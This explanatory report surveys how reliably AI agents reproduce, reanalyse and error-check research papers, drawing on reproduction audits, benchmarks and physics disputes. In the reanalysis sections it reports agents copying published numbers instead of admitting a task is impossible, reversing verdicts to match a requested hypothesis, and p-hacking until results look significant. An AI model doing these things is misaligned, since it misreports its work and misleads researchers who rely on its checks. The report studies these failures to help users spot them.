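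Experiments were more robust than observational studies in SCORE. Aczel and colleagues found that results from large samples were about as sensitive to analysts' choices as results from small ones. A large sample reduces the role of luck in who took part, but analysts still have to decide how to treat missing records.

A p-value just below 0.05 is a reason for extra caution. Brodeur and colleagues found a sharp increase in the number of published test statistics just past the threshold for significance, and no such increase in the reanalyses, probably because authors or journals favoured analyses that just reached significance. The economists' result, at three standard errors from zero, is well past the threshold.

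The Center for Open Science reports that measures of reproducibility, robustness and replicability were only weakly related across SCORE, so passing one check is weak evidence that a paper would pass the others. People can predict with some success which claims will replicate, but no single feature of a paper is enough to predict this.

### Machine learning papers and AI auditors

Human teams produced all the rates so far, but the next one, from machine learning, comes from AI agents. In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the agents downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the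 experiments and compared the output with the paper claim by claim. They completed 105 reproductions, reproducing more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only 8.

A second Chinese account, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), gives the same 34 and 8 but counts them out of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The share of papers above 80% is 8% or 9% with either total.

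The audit's score combines the papers' failures with the agents' failures and with obstacles that are nobody's mistake, so it doesn't show that more than nine in ten of the best machine learning papers are wrong. Suppose an agent reproduces a true claim 80% of the time, and a flawless paper makes five claims. To score above 80%, the agent has to reproduce all five, which it will do only about a third of the time (0.8⁵) if its failures are independent. At a success rate of 50% per claim, about 3% of flawless papers would pass. To separate the papers' failures from the agents', the auditors would need to run the same agents on papers that people had already reproduced. The experiment on 48 verified social science papers did this, and even the best agents failed to match most of the tables closely, although they worked without the authors' code.

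Some of the reasons for failure that 程 lists, such as broken software dependencies, would not have counted against a paper elsewhere. The Institute for Replication's teams simply repaired those. Four papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can rerun those experiments, even if they were sound. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one paper at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. If an auditor cannot afford a paper's largest experiment, the claim that depends on it stays unconfirmed, whether or not it is true.

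Other discrepancies do look like flaws. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many.

A second project on the same conference shows how much a result can depend on who checks it. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 accepted papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results, and some of the falsifications turned out to be wrong. Many other attempts were inconclusive because files were missing or the tests were too small. The organisers had offered early participants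 $20 each in computing credit (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*), far less than the median cost of $8,900.

Agents can also look for discrepancies by reading a paper's code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used this method to audit 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine learning conference. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, they report 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code they could retrieve, with a median of seven per paper. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged only 1.7% incorrect. Most of the discrepancies were gaps in the code or differences between the code and the paper's description of it, but the audit also found bugs and serious problems of method. Only 8% of papers had code that the agent could find for every result it tried to trace. Most machine learning papers therefore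 contain discrepancies, so an assistant that finds one has found a common problem.

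## How reliable an assistant's reanalysis of data is

To reanalyze a study, an assistant may have to run the economists' code, rebuild their analysis from the description in the paper, or decide whether the resulting estimates support the claim. Current models are much better at the first than at the other two, so a good score for running code is weak evidence that an assistant's verdict on a paper is reliable.

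### Running the authors' code

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, collected 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. In most tasks, an AI agent had to reproduce a published result, such as a coefficient, that the papers' code produces. They kept only results that were the same in three manual runs, so that a wrong answer would be the agent's fault, and removed titles, names and other identifying details from the files.

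Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Many of Codex's failures had little to do with statistics. It gave no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because a software package was missing or the code pointed to a folder on the authors' computer. Claude Code fixed such problems every time.

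Chatbots were far worse at reanalysis in 2024, when an experiment compared them with people. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the article, code or data themselves. The models were mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

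| | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with ChatGPT's help found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could in theory affect the claims) as teams without it. The experiment can't show why, but people may have searched less carefully because they expected ChatGPT to do it. The AI-led teams did not raise significantly more false alarms than the others. They mainly failed by missing errors, though the average team across all three groups also missed about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about.

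The rise from 37% to 93.4% overstates the progress somewhat, because the two projects used different papers and the 2024 version of ChatGPT could run only Python, while the original code was in Stata or R. Today's agents can install software and fix broken scripts, which removes most of that obstacle. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test whether people still find fewer major errors when a current model helps them, since their tasks involved producing results rather than finding mistakes.

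If the economists have shared their code, then, a good current agent should be able to run it and see whether it produces $24.

### Rebuilding an analysis without the code

In the experiment on 48 verified papers described earlier, even the best agents closely matched only about a fifth of the tables when they had to work from a description. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used a single study and varied the information available to the agents. They asked Claude Code (now with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) to reproduce 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's 2014 study of immigration and welfare attitudes, with ten runs in each condition.

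With the authors' code, Claude Code and Codex both reproduced the tables perfectly except for one cell, where the paper misprints two significance stars beside a z-score that warrants only one. With only the description of the methods, they matched a coefficient, its z-score and its stars exactly about 1% of the time or less. Claude Code still got the coefficient's sign and significance right 69% of the time, and Codex 78%.

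Most of the persistent errors the researchers inspected came from choices that neither the paper nor its supplement mentions. In one survey, for example, 999,996 in the income column means the person gave no answer. An analyst who doesn't know this will treat that person as earning almost a million.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo et al., 2026) tested the same ability on 180 studies from SCORE. For each study, Claude Opus 4.7 received the paper, the data and a short statement of the claim, but not the authors' code. It had to choose one reasonable analysis, run it, and report whether the result supported the claim. The researchers repeated this five times per study, averaged the effect sizes and took the majority verdict.

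Eleven studies yielded no usable effect size. In the other 169, Claude reached the paper's conclusion 80% of the time. Its average effect size was within 0.05 (in Cohen's d) of the published one in 24% of studies and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, came within 0.05 in 34% and 31% of studies, and reached the papers' conclusions about as often as Claude did.

The 24% is partly due to the data the model was given. Where the original data were unavailable, the researchers gave it data from an attempted replication, and effects are often smaller in new data. The model came within 0.05 in 40% of the 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, most of them with the original data.

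In the training study, a d of 0.05 is about $9 a week and a d of 0.20 is about $36. Even in those 82 studies, the model's estimate differed from the published effect by more than 0.05 in 60% of cases and by more than 0.20 in 35%. An $18 gap is therefore not unusual for an assistant working without the code.

A few misses were basic errors. In nine runs, the model ran a rank-based test on a sample of five, then reported the sum of the ranks, 15, as if it were a z-score, which converts to a Cohen's d of about 40,000. The researchers excluded these runs and eleven others with wildly implausible values, out of 6,300. Errors like this are easier to spot than a wrong guess about an undocumented choice.

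### Accuracy, or a pull towards the published answer

For the 82 studies, Holtdirk and colleagues compared the model with the human reanalysts from SCORE's robustness study.

| Agreement with the paper, 82 studies | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

These figures measure agreement with the paper, so they don't show that the model is more accurate than people. An assistant that endorsed every paper without opening the data would agree with 100% of the conclusions.

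The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' averages. With 82 studies, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.32. If the model and the human analysts were both getting close to the right answer, their estimates would probably resemble each other more than that.

Holtdirk and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve bias. They told the model to use the paper's methods section as a guide, whereas the human analysts were free to choose their own methods. Someone who follows the original method will usually get a result closer to the published one. But the model did almost as well without that guide. Across the full set of studies, the share within 0.05 was still 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract.

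The same comparison is evidence against the model having copied its numbers, since an abstract contains few of them. The researchers also asked the model what it remembered about each paper. It claimed to recall 14 of the 180, and none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published one. Telling the model to approach the claim as a supporter or as a sceptic made little difference. It agreed with 82% of conclusions as a supporter and 77% as a sceptic.

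In all these versions, the model was given the published claim, including the effect and its direction, and one of its three possible verdicts was "same conclusion as original study". The experiment therefore can't rule out that seeing the published answer influenced the verdict. A cleaner test would use a neutral question, such as whether training changes earnings, and hide the published answer until the model had given its own.

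Tasks where the published number is the wrong answer give more direct evidence that the paper influences an agent's answer. The 221-task benchmark includes ten tasks that nobody can complete because data or code is missing, so the correct response is to say that. Without the paper, Claude Code and Codex both did so every time. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper as a PDF, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not calculate it. With ten tasks and three runs, 63.3% means 19 correct answers out of 30, so the exact figure is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 30 to 19.

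In a further test, the researchers again gave the agents the PDF and told them to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones. Codex's score on the impossible tasks dropped from 90% to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%. The paper compares this with the 100% Claude Code scored without the PDF, but the fairer comparison is with the 63.3% it scored with the PDF and without the instruction. Seeing the published answer had already lowered Claude Code's score, and the instruction did not lower it further.

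Knowing which paper they are working on may help agents too. Alizadeh and colleagues also ran both agents on 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench, an older test of whether agents can run authors' code. Both agents got every task right when they could see titles and authors' names. When these were removed, Claude Code got 88.9% right and Codex 76.5%. The researchers suspect that the agents had been retrieving or inferring some answers. Or removing the names may have made some of the code harder to run, since Codex failed to produce an answer on about 17% of tasks, up from zero.

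An assistant that says it reproduced the $24 figure may have only read it in the abstract. The user can check this by asking for the code and its output, and running the code again.

Hiding the published results altogether would make it harder for an analyst to work out what the authors did. In the experiment with 72 coefficients, Codex's exact matches rose from 1% to 39% when it could see the published tables as well as the methods. In some runs, Codex probably worked out which statistical routine and rounding the authors had used. It makes sense for the assistant to do its first analysis without seeing the results, save it, and only then use the published numbers to find where the two analyses differ.

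### From estimates to a verdict

An agent can also run an analysis correctly and then misjudge what the results mean. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 19 claims that SCORE's researchers had already tested on new data. In the main experiment, the agents had the new data and the replicators' code, and had to decide whether each claim had met the criteria for a successful replication. The models were older. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both scored about 96 out of 100 for carrying out the analysis, but o3 agreed with the human verdict on only 11 claims and GPT-5 on 15.

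The paper gives two different counts of how many of the 19 claims replicated, and only one of them, 14, fits the agents' scores. An agent that always answered "replicated" would therefore have agreed with the humans on 14 claims, compared with 15 for GPT-5 and 11 for o3. The scores also imply that GPT-5 recognised all five failed replications and misjudged four of the successful ones, so its mistakes did not favour the published findings. GPT-5 agreed with the humans less often when it had to write the code itself.

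Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues argue that researchers should assess an agent's analysis in two layers. The design layer is the choice of variables, sample and statistical model that produces the estimates. The verdict layer is the step from those estimates to a statement such as "the hypothesis is supported". Ideally, a rule fixed in advance governs that step, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Variety in the design layer is useful because it shows how much the estimates depend on the analyst's choices, but in the verdict layer it is dangerous because someone with fifty estimates and no rule can pick whichever conclusion they like.

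To test the two layers separately, they gave both agents the data from a study in which 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Each agent analyzed the data 20 times under each of three instructions. With a neutral instruction, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18. Most of these estimates were indistinguishable from zero, as were most of those from a sample of the human teams. Claude Code concluded in 2 of its 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in 3.

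A second instruction told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code then declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could easily be chance. Codex declared support in 5 runs, up from 3. Someone who checked only Claude Code's estimates would have noticed almost no change, even though its usual conclusion had reversed.

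Claude Code arguably did as it was told, but users may give such instructions without realising what they are asking for. To use an example from Alizadeh and colleagues, a researcher who tells an agent to "make sure our reproduction aligns with the published findings" may think they are asking it to be careful.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues attribute Claude Code's switch mainly to plans that lacked an explicit rule for reaching a verdict. Under the neutral instruction, 11 of its 20 plans had such a rule, compared with 8 of 20 under the second instruction. Of the 12 runs without a rule under the second instruction, at least 10 declared support.

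Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, though. The agent declared support in 18 runs, so it must have done so in at least six of the eight that had a rule. Under the neutral instruction, it did so in none of the 11 runs with a rule. Some of the rules may have been easier to satisfy, and the agent also seems to have stopped using them: the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. In one run, Claude Code decided that it was enough for 16 of 18 effects to point in the right direction. So even if the assistant writes down a rule before it starts, that may not be enough. The user should also check that the conclusion follows from the rule.

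A third instruction told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed some of their methods but not their average estimates, and Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose only from 2 to 5. Human teams with anti-immigration views reported slightly more negative effects than neutral teams. On this one dataset, the agents' estimates were therefore less sensitive to a stated belief than people's estimates were to their own beliefs. However, at least one agent's verdict was very sensitive to a request.

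### Searching until something is significant

An assistant's estimates are also unreliable when a user asks for a striking result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, created datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. The expected rate for an honest test is 5%. An analyst reporting the best of several independent tests would need to run 15 to reach 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵) and 41 to reach 88%.

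This is p-hacking, or hunting for significance. These models are much newer than those in the other experiments, so the problem persists in better models. Some agents tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not fix the error rate because they had looked at the data before deciding which tests to count.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that works because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. Suppose the agent settles on an analysis with a p-value of 0.03. The researchers reset it and give it the same instruction with many random subsamples of the data. They measure how often it picks that analysis overall, and how often it does so when the subsample makes the result look at least as favourable as the original. They divide the second frequency by the first and call the ratio λ.

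λ is 1 if the results don't influence the agent's choice, and 2 if the agent picks the analysis twice as often when it looks good. By Bayes' rule, the chance of seeing a p-value this small when there is no effect, given that the agent chose this analysis, is λ times the ordinary p-value. With a λ of 2, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It requires many extra runs, and it doesn't account for a user changing the instructions after seeing the first results.

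The agents behaved inconsistently on real data. With data from a well-known minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. With data on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, but was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

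An assistant asked to find something wrong with the training study may likewise search for an analysis that shrinks the effect. Gunsilius and colleagues did not test this case. Holtdirk and colleagues found that a sceptical instruction reduced the model's agreement with the papers by only three percentage points, but their model had to commit to a single analysis. An assistant that can run several analyses should tell the user how many it ran and the result of each.

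### Comparing its own analysis with the authors'

An assistant that reanalyzes a study's data has to judge whether its own analysis is better than the published one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on tasks from its staff's everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October 2026 round averaged 65% against the standards that Epoch applies to human work. A month later, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

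Epoch's tasks range from planning research projects to graphic design, so the result may not fully apply to statistics. The bias it shows is the opposite of the pull towards published answers, but the two may arise in different situations. The agents that took numbers from a PDF had no result of their own, whereas Epoch's models had finished work to compare with someone else's. An assistant that has just calculated $6 is in the same position as Epoch's models. The user can reduce the risk of bias by giving both analyses to a colleague or a different model without revealing which one came from the economists.

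## How reliable an assistant is at finding errors in papers

An assistant that has the paper but not the data can still look for errors by redoing the arithmetic, following derivations line by line and comparing the text with the tables. Suppose the economists' article also reports that weekly earnings have a standard deviation of $400. A plain comparison of two groups of 1,000 would then have a standard error of about $18, not $8, and a gain of $24 would no longer be significant. The assistant seems to have found an error that changes the article's conclusion.

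The assistant may also have raised a false alarm. If the economists adjusted for what each worker earned before the programme, their standard error depends only on the variation that earlier earnings leave unexplained. To bring it down to $8, the adjustment would have to account for about 80% of the variation (1 − 179²/400²), which is a large share but possible if most people's pay changes little from year to year. An assistant might not think of this, though a labour economist probably would straight away.

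### Hit rate and precision

Researchers usually report a checker's hit rate, the share of real errors it finds. A user who receives a flag needs to know the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right, which can differ greatly from the hit rate. In an invented example, a checker reads 1,000 papers, 50 of which have a conclusion-changing error. It flags 90% of those 50 papers and 20% of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of the 235 flagged papers, about 19%, have such an error.

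| | Paper has the error | Paper is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The checker's hit rate is 90%, but only 45 of its 235 flags are right, a precision of 19%. If half of the papers had the error, the same checker would produce 450 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 82%. A test that uses only flawed papers can't reveal the low precision, because false alarms come from papers without the error.

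False alarms also add up within a paper. If an assistant wrongly objects to 1% of sound statements, it will raise an average of two false alarms in a flawless paper with 200 checkable statements. If its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one in 87% of such papers (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

### Errors that authors admitted

To measure a hit rate, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called SPOT, which contains 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers' own authors had acknowledged the errors, 59 of which led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction. The largest groups were faulty equations or proofs (37), duplicated images (27) and conflicts between text, tables and figures (18). Only six errors concerned statistics or the set-up of an experiment, so SPOT is a weak guide to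 how well a model would judge the training study's methods.

The researchers gave ten models the text and images of each paper and asked for every error and its location. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the listed errors on average, and 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

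The models rarely found the same errors when they were run again. In a single run o3 found about 18% of the errors, but four runs together found 38%. A user can therefore catch more errors by running a checker several times, but will also get more false alarms. Specialists in mathematics and materials science who read the models' output found misunderstandings typical of students. The models lost track of calculations that a paper didn't spell out in full and overlooked conventions of the field.

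The 6.1% probably understates o3's precision, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match their list of errors as false. They thought it very unlikely that models were finding real errors that weren't on the list, but a later study of machine learning papers, described below, confirmed several mistakes per paper. If each SPOT paper also had four small unlisted mistakes, a perfect checker would raise 423 flags, but only 91 would match the list, so its measured precision would be about 22%.

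### Errors that researchers planted

Admitted errors are scarce and often poorly documented. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested leading models from mid-2025 on papers their authors had withdrawn, but the withdrawal notes often didn't specify the mistake. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, avoided this problem by planting errors. They had two language models alter peer-reviewed machine learning papers so that a key claim no longer held, producing 713 altered papers. They then asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain a serious error.

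GPT-5 did best, ranking the planted error among its top ten passages in 39.1% of the papers and among its top three in 19.2%. The other models' top-ten scores ranged from 19.8% to 35.2%. The test doesn't penalise a model for flagging nine sound passages along with the altered one, so it gives no usable figure for precision, the share of flagged passages that contain an error. The difference between 21.1% in SPOT and 39.1% in this test doesn't measure progress between May and November 2025, because the papers, errors and scoring all differed.

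Models scored far higher on a test from October 2026. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 models reports of clinical trials with known methodological errors. Гоменюк (2026) describes the experiment in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, compared with about 27% for human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna found 86%. Depending on the model, a review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes on average.

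The team used two sets of papers. The first came from an older study in which 607 people had reviewed manuscripts containing errors. That study might have been in the models' training data, so the second set consisted of randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, with the reviewers' identities hidden. Anthropic makes both graders and the winning model, though using a fixed key reduces the scope for favouritism.

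The human score is low but believable. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, a paper about reporting standards for trials, cites a similar experiment, possibly the same one, in which investigators put nine significant errors into trial manuscripts. The average reviewer found three, and nearly a quarter found one or none. An assistant that checks a trial report for well-known errors of method will therefore probably catch many that the journal's reviewers missed.

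Гоменюк gives no false-alarm figures, so a user can't judge from the 99% how far to trust a flag. A model that objected to the randomisation, blinding and sample size of every trial it read would also find most errors of those types.

Planted errors also leave some abilities untested. The person who plants an error must be able to describe it in an answer key, which favours familiar types such as a biased method of assigning patients to groups. Authors and reviewers have already missed the errors that survive in real papers, so those errors are likely to be harder to see. A planted error may also contradict parts of the text that the planter forgot to change, whereas a real one often runs consistently through the whole paper. For example, miscounting the 100 supervisors as trained would leave the tables in the economists' article consistent with one another.

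### How many flags experts confirm

Measuring precision requires running a checker on ordinary papers and examining what it flags. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Err Is Human* with a checker based on GPT-5. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and claims that contradict the paper's own results. A second copy reviewed the list and removed what it classified as false alarms. The instructions excluded matters of judgement, including experimental design.

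The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading machine learning conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics. At NeurIPS, one of the conferences, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't explain all of that rise, because the number also grew when the checker read only the first ten pages.

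People then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. There was almost one false alarm per paper. The reviewers were the study's own authors and knew that the checker had flagged each passage, so they may have confirmed flags somewhat too readily. They sampled only papers with at least one flag that the checker had marked as potentially substantive, so precision may differ in other papers.

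Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics, at 67%, and worst on cross-references, at 54%.

Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor. The reviewers called 86 of them substantive, a broad label for any mistake that could change some results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million sentence pairs when the real figure was about 0.3 million, which could mislead a reader without affecting the results. In another, the authors tried to prove that their method always gives different graphs different representations, but one step of the proof didn't follow. That mistake removes the support for the theorem, although the theorem might still be true. The count of substantive mistakes therefore overstates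 how many change a paper's conclusions.

This study also helps to explain o3's poor precision on SPOT. If o3 found about 19 of the 91 errors and 6.1% of its flags were right, it must have raised a little over 300 flags, or just under four per paper. The GPT-5 checker raised only slightly more per paper. GPT-5 is a better model and had a second pass to remove false alarms, but much of the gap between 6.1% and 83.2% probably comes from the scoring. SPOT accepted only errors that an author had publicly admitted, while the GPT-5 study accepted any real mistake, however small.

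Weaker models given a vaguer question do worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three older open-weight models whether articles from eight journals contained "any clear errors" in the design or application of their methods, and told them not to mention errors they were unsure about. Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal. GPT-OSS answered yes for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal, and DeepSeek R1 for 58% to 86%. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal.

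Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand. Some of the claimed errors were wrong, and some were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two looked as though they might be serious, and both were too complex for him to be sure.

A checker that flags 99% of articles gives its user almost no information about any one of them, since it would very likely have flagged a flawless article too. The GPT-5 checker flagged just as large a share of its papers, so knowing that it had flagged a paper was no more informative. Its individual criticisms were useful because each identified a particular formula or sentence and gave a reason that a person could verify. An assistant should do the same, and should treat its overall impression that a paper "has problems" as close to worthless.

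### Proofs and counterexamples

Reported errors are easiest to verify in mathematics. A counterexample, a single case in which a claimed theorem fails, can be difficult to find but is usually much quicker to check. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI on a few dozen published papers in his own areas of research. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real. One was in a paper he co-wrote in 2023, which had a calculation he had long been unsure about. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol flagged an incorrect description of certain mathematical objects in the proof of one theorem.

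It is encouraging that all five of the AI's flags were right, but a checker whose flags are right only 70% of the time would get five out of five about one time in six (0.7⁵). Nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

A larger search shows how much the count depends on what qualifies as an error. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), which covers counterexamples to claims in mathematics preprints.

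| Worst problem found | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 28% | 22% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1% |

Of the older papers, 64% contain a false statement and 6% have a serious error. The 6% figure is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to rely on a theorem.

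Only two of the 137 newer papers had a major error, compared with about eight expected at the older papers' rate. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck alone. One likely reason is that mathematicians have begun to check their drafts with AI before posting them, although the two groups of papers may differ in other ways. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues told him that they do this and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. If this explanation is right, an assistant will find fewer errors in new papers than in old ones.

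### Two disputes in physics

In late 2026, AI models disagreed with physicists in two widely discussed cases. The models were mostly right in one, but in the other, specialists quickly found that some of the errors the model reported were its own mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer in the clinical trial study, was involved in both cases, so a weaker model alone can't explain the difference.

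The first case began as a test of the models. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer worked out by an expert. A typical problem would take a leading specialist up to a day. The team rewrote the questions so that the answers were hard-to-guess numbers. For example, one contributor had asked for a formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The team added values for the axion's mass, its speed and the material's properties, and asked for the resulting rate.

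In a 50-problem test, GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to score in the high eighties, with Opus 5.5 close behind. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists who ran the test, who said that when the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the models, and Astra in particular, insisted that the experts' answers were wrong. The team went back to the experts, and several found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. With the answers corrected, Astra had solved 49 of the problems and Opus 46.

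Astra's score rose from the high eighties to 98%, which means the experts had got about five of their own 50 problems wrong. Astra had originally disagreed with them about six times, so it was right in roughly five disputes out of six. That rate depends heavily on the model. GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the problems. Even if those included all five that the experts had got wrong, it would have been right in only about five of its 34 or so disagreements with the original answers.

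Astra was also less reliable without web access, failing three more problems and wrongly dismissing two of those as impossible to solve. An assistant that concludes from memory that a derivation cannot work should therefore read the papers the derivation relies on before it tells anyone. But reading other papers can also cause errors. With web access, Opus got one problem wrong because it used starting values from a related paper instead of those specified in the question.

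Other physics tests have had faulty answers. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes how Yale physicists regraded leading benchmarks, including two on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32% and 47%. They found that broken evaluations had made the best models look much weaker than they were. Models' published scores for finding errors in papers may be too low for the same reason.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) summarises the second case, an audit of astrophysics papers that Casey Handmer carried out with Opus 5.5 and announced on X. The project indexed about 150,000 papers and screened about 50,000 of them for signs such as plagiarism, leftover chatbot text and retractions. The screening found very little. The project examined only 659 papers in detail, the 200 most cited and 459 added later, and reported 872 "major errors" in them.

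Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked what was behind the number. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first item on the list was about a 2015 paper that simulated how galaxies' chemical make-up relates to their mass. According to the audit, the simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. The audit's proposed correction relied on a single calibration, which specialists avoid because each one has known uncertainties. Torrey had little reason to protect the paper, since he had co-written a study that criticised its claim.

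Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own. That is plausible, but we can't estimate the audit's precision from a few claims about papers that one specialist happened to know, because they aren't a random sample. Even if Torrey had picked four flags at random and found all four wrong, as many as half of the rest could still be right.

The physics test produced better challenges partly because its questions had definite answers. When Astra and an expert reached different numbers, at least one of them had made a mistake or had read the question differently, and the expert could go through the calculation to find out. Whether a simulation "matches" observations, by contrast, depends on how close a match has to be. By this report's definitions, the choice of calibration is defensible and not a flaw, and there is no limit to how many errors an audit can report if it counts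 such choices. Some of the audit's other claims were more definite. For example, a derivation could settle the fourth claim, that the method in a 2018 paper on simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, although the paper promises that it does.

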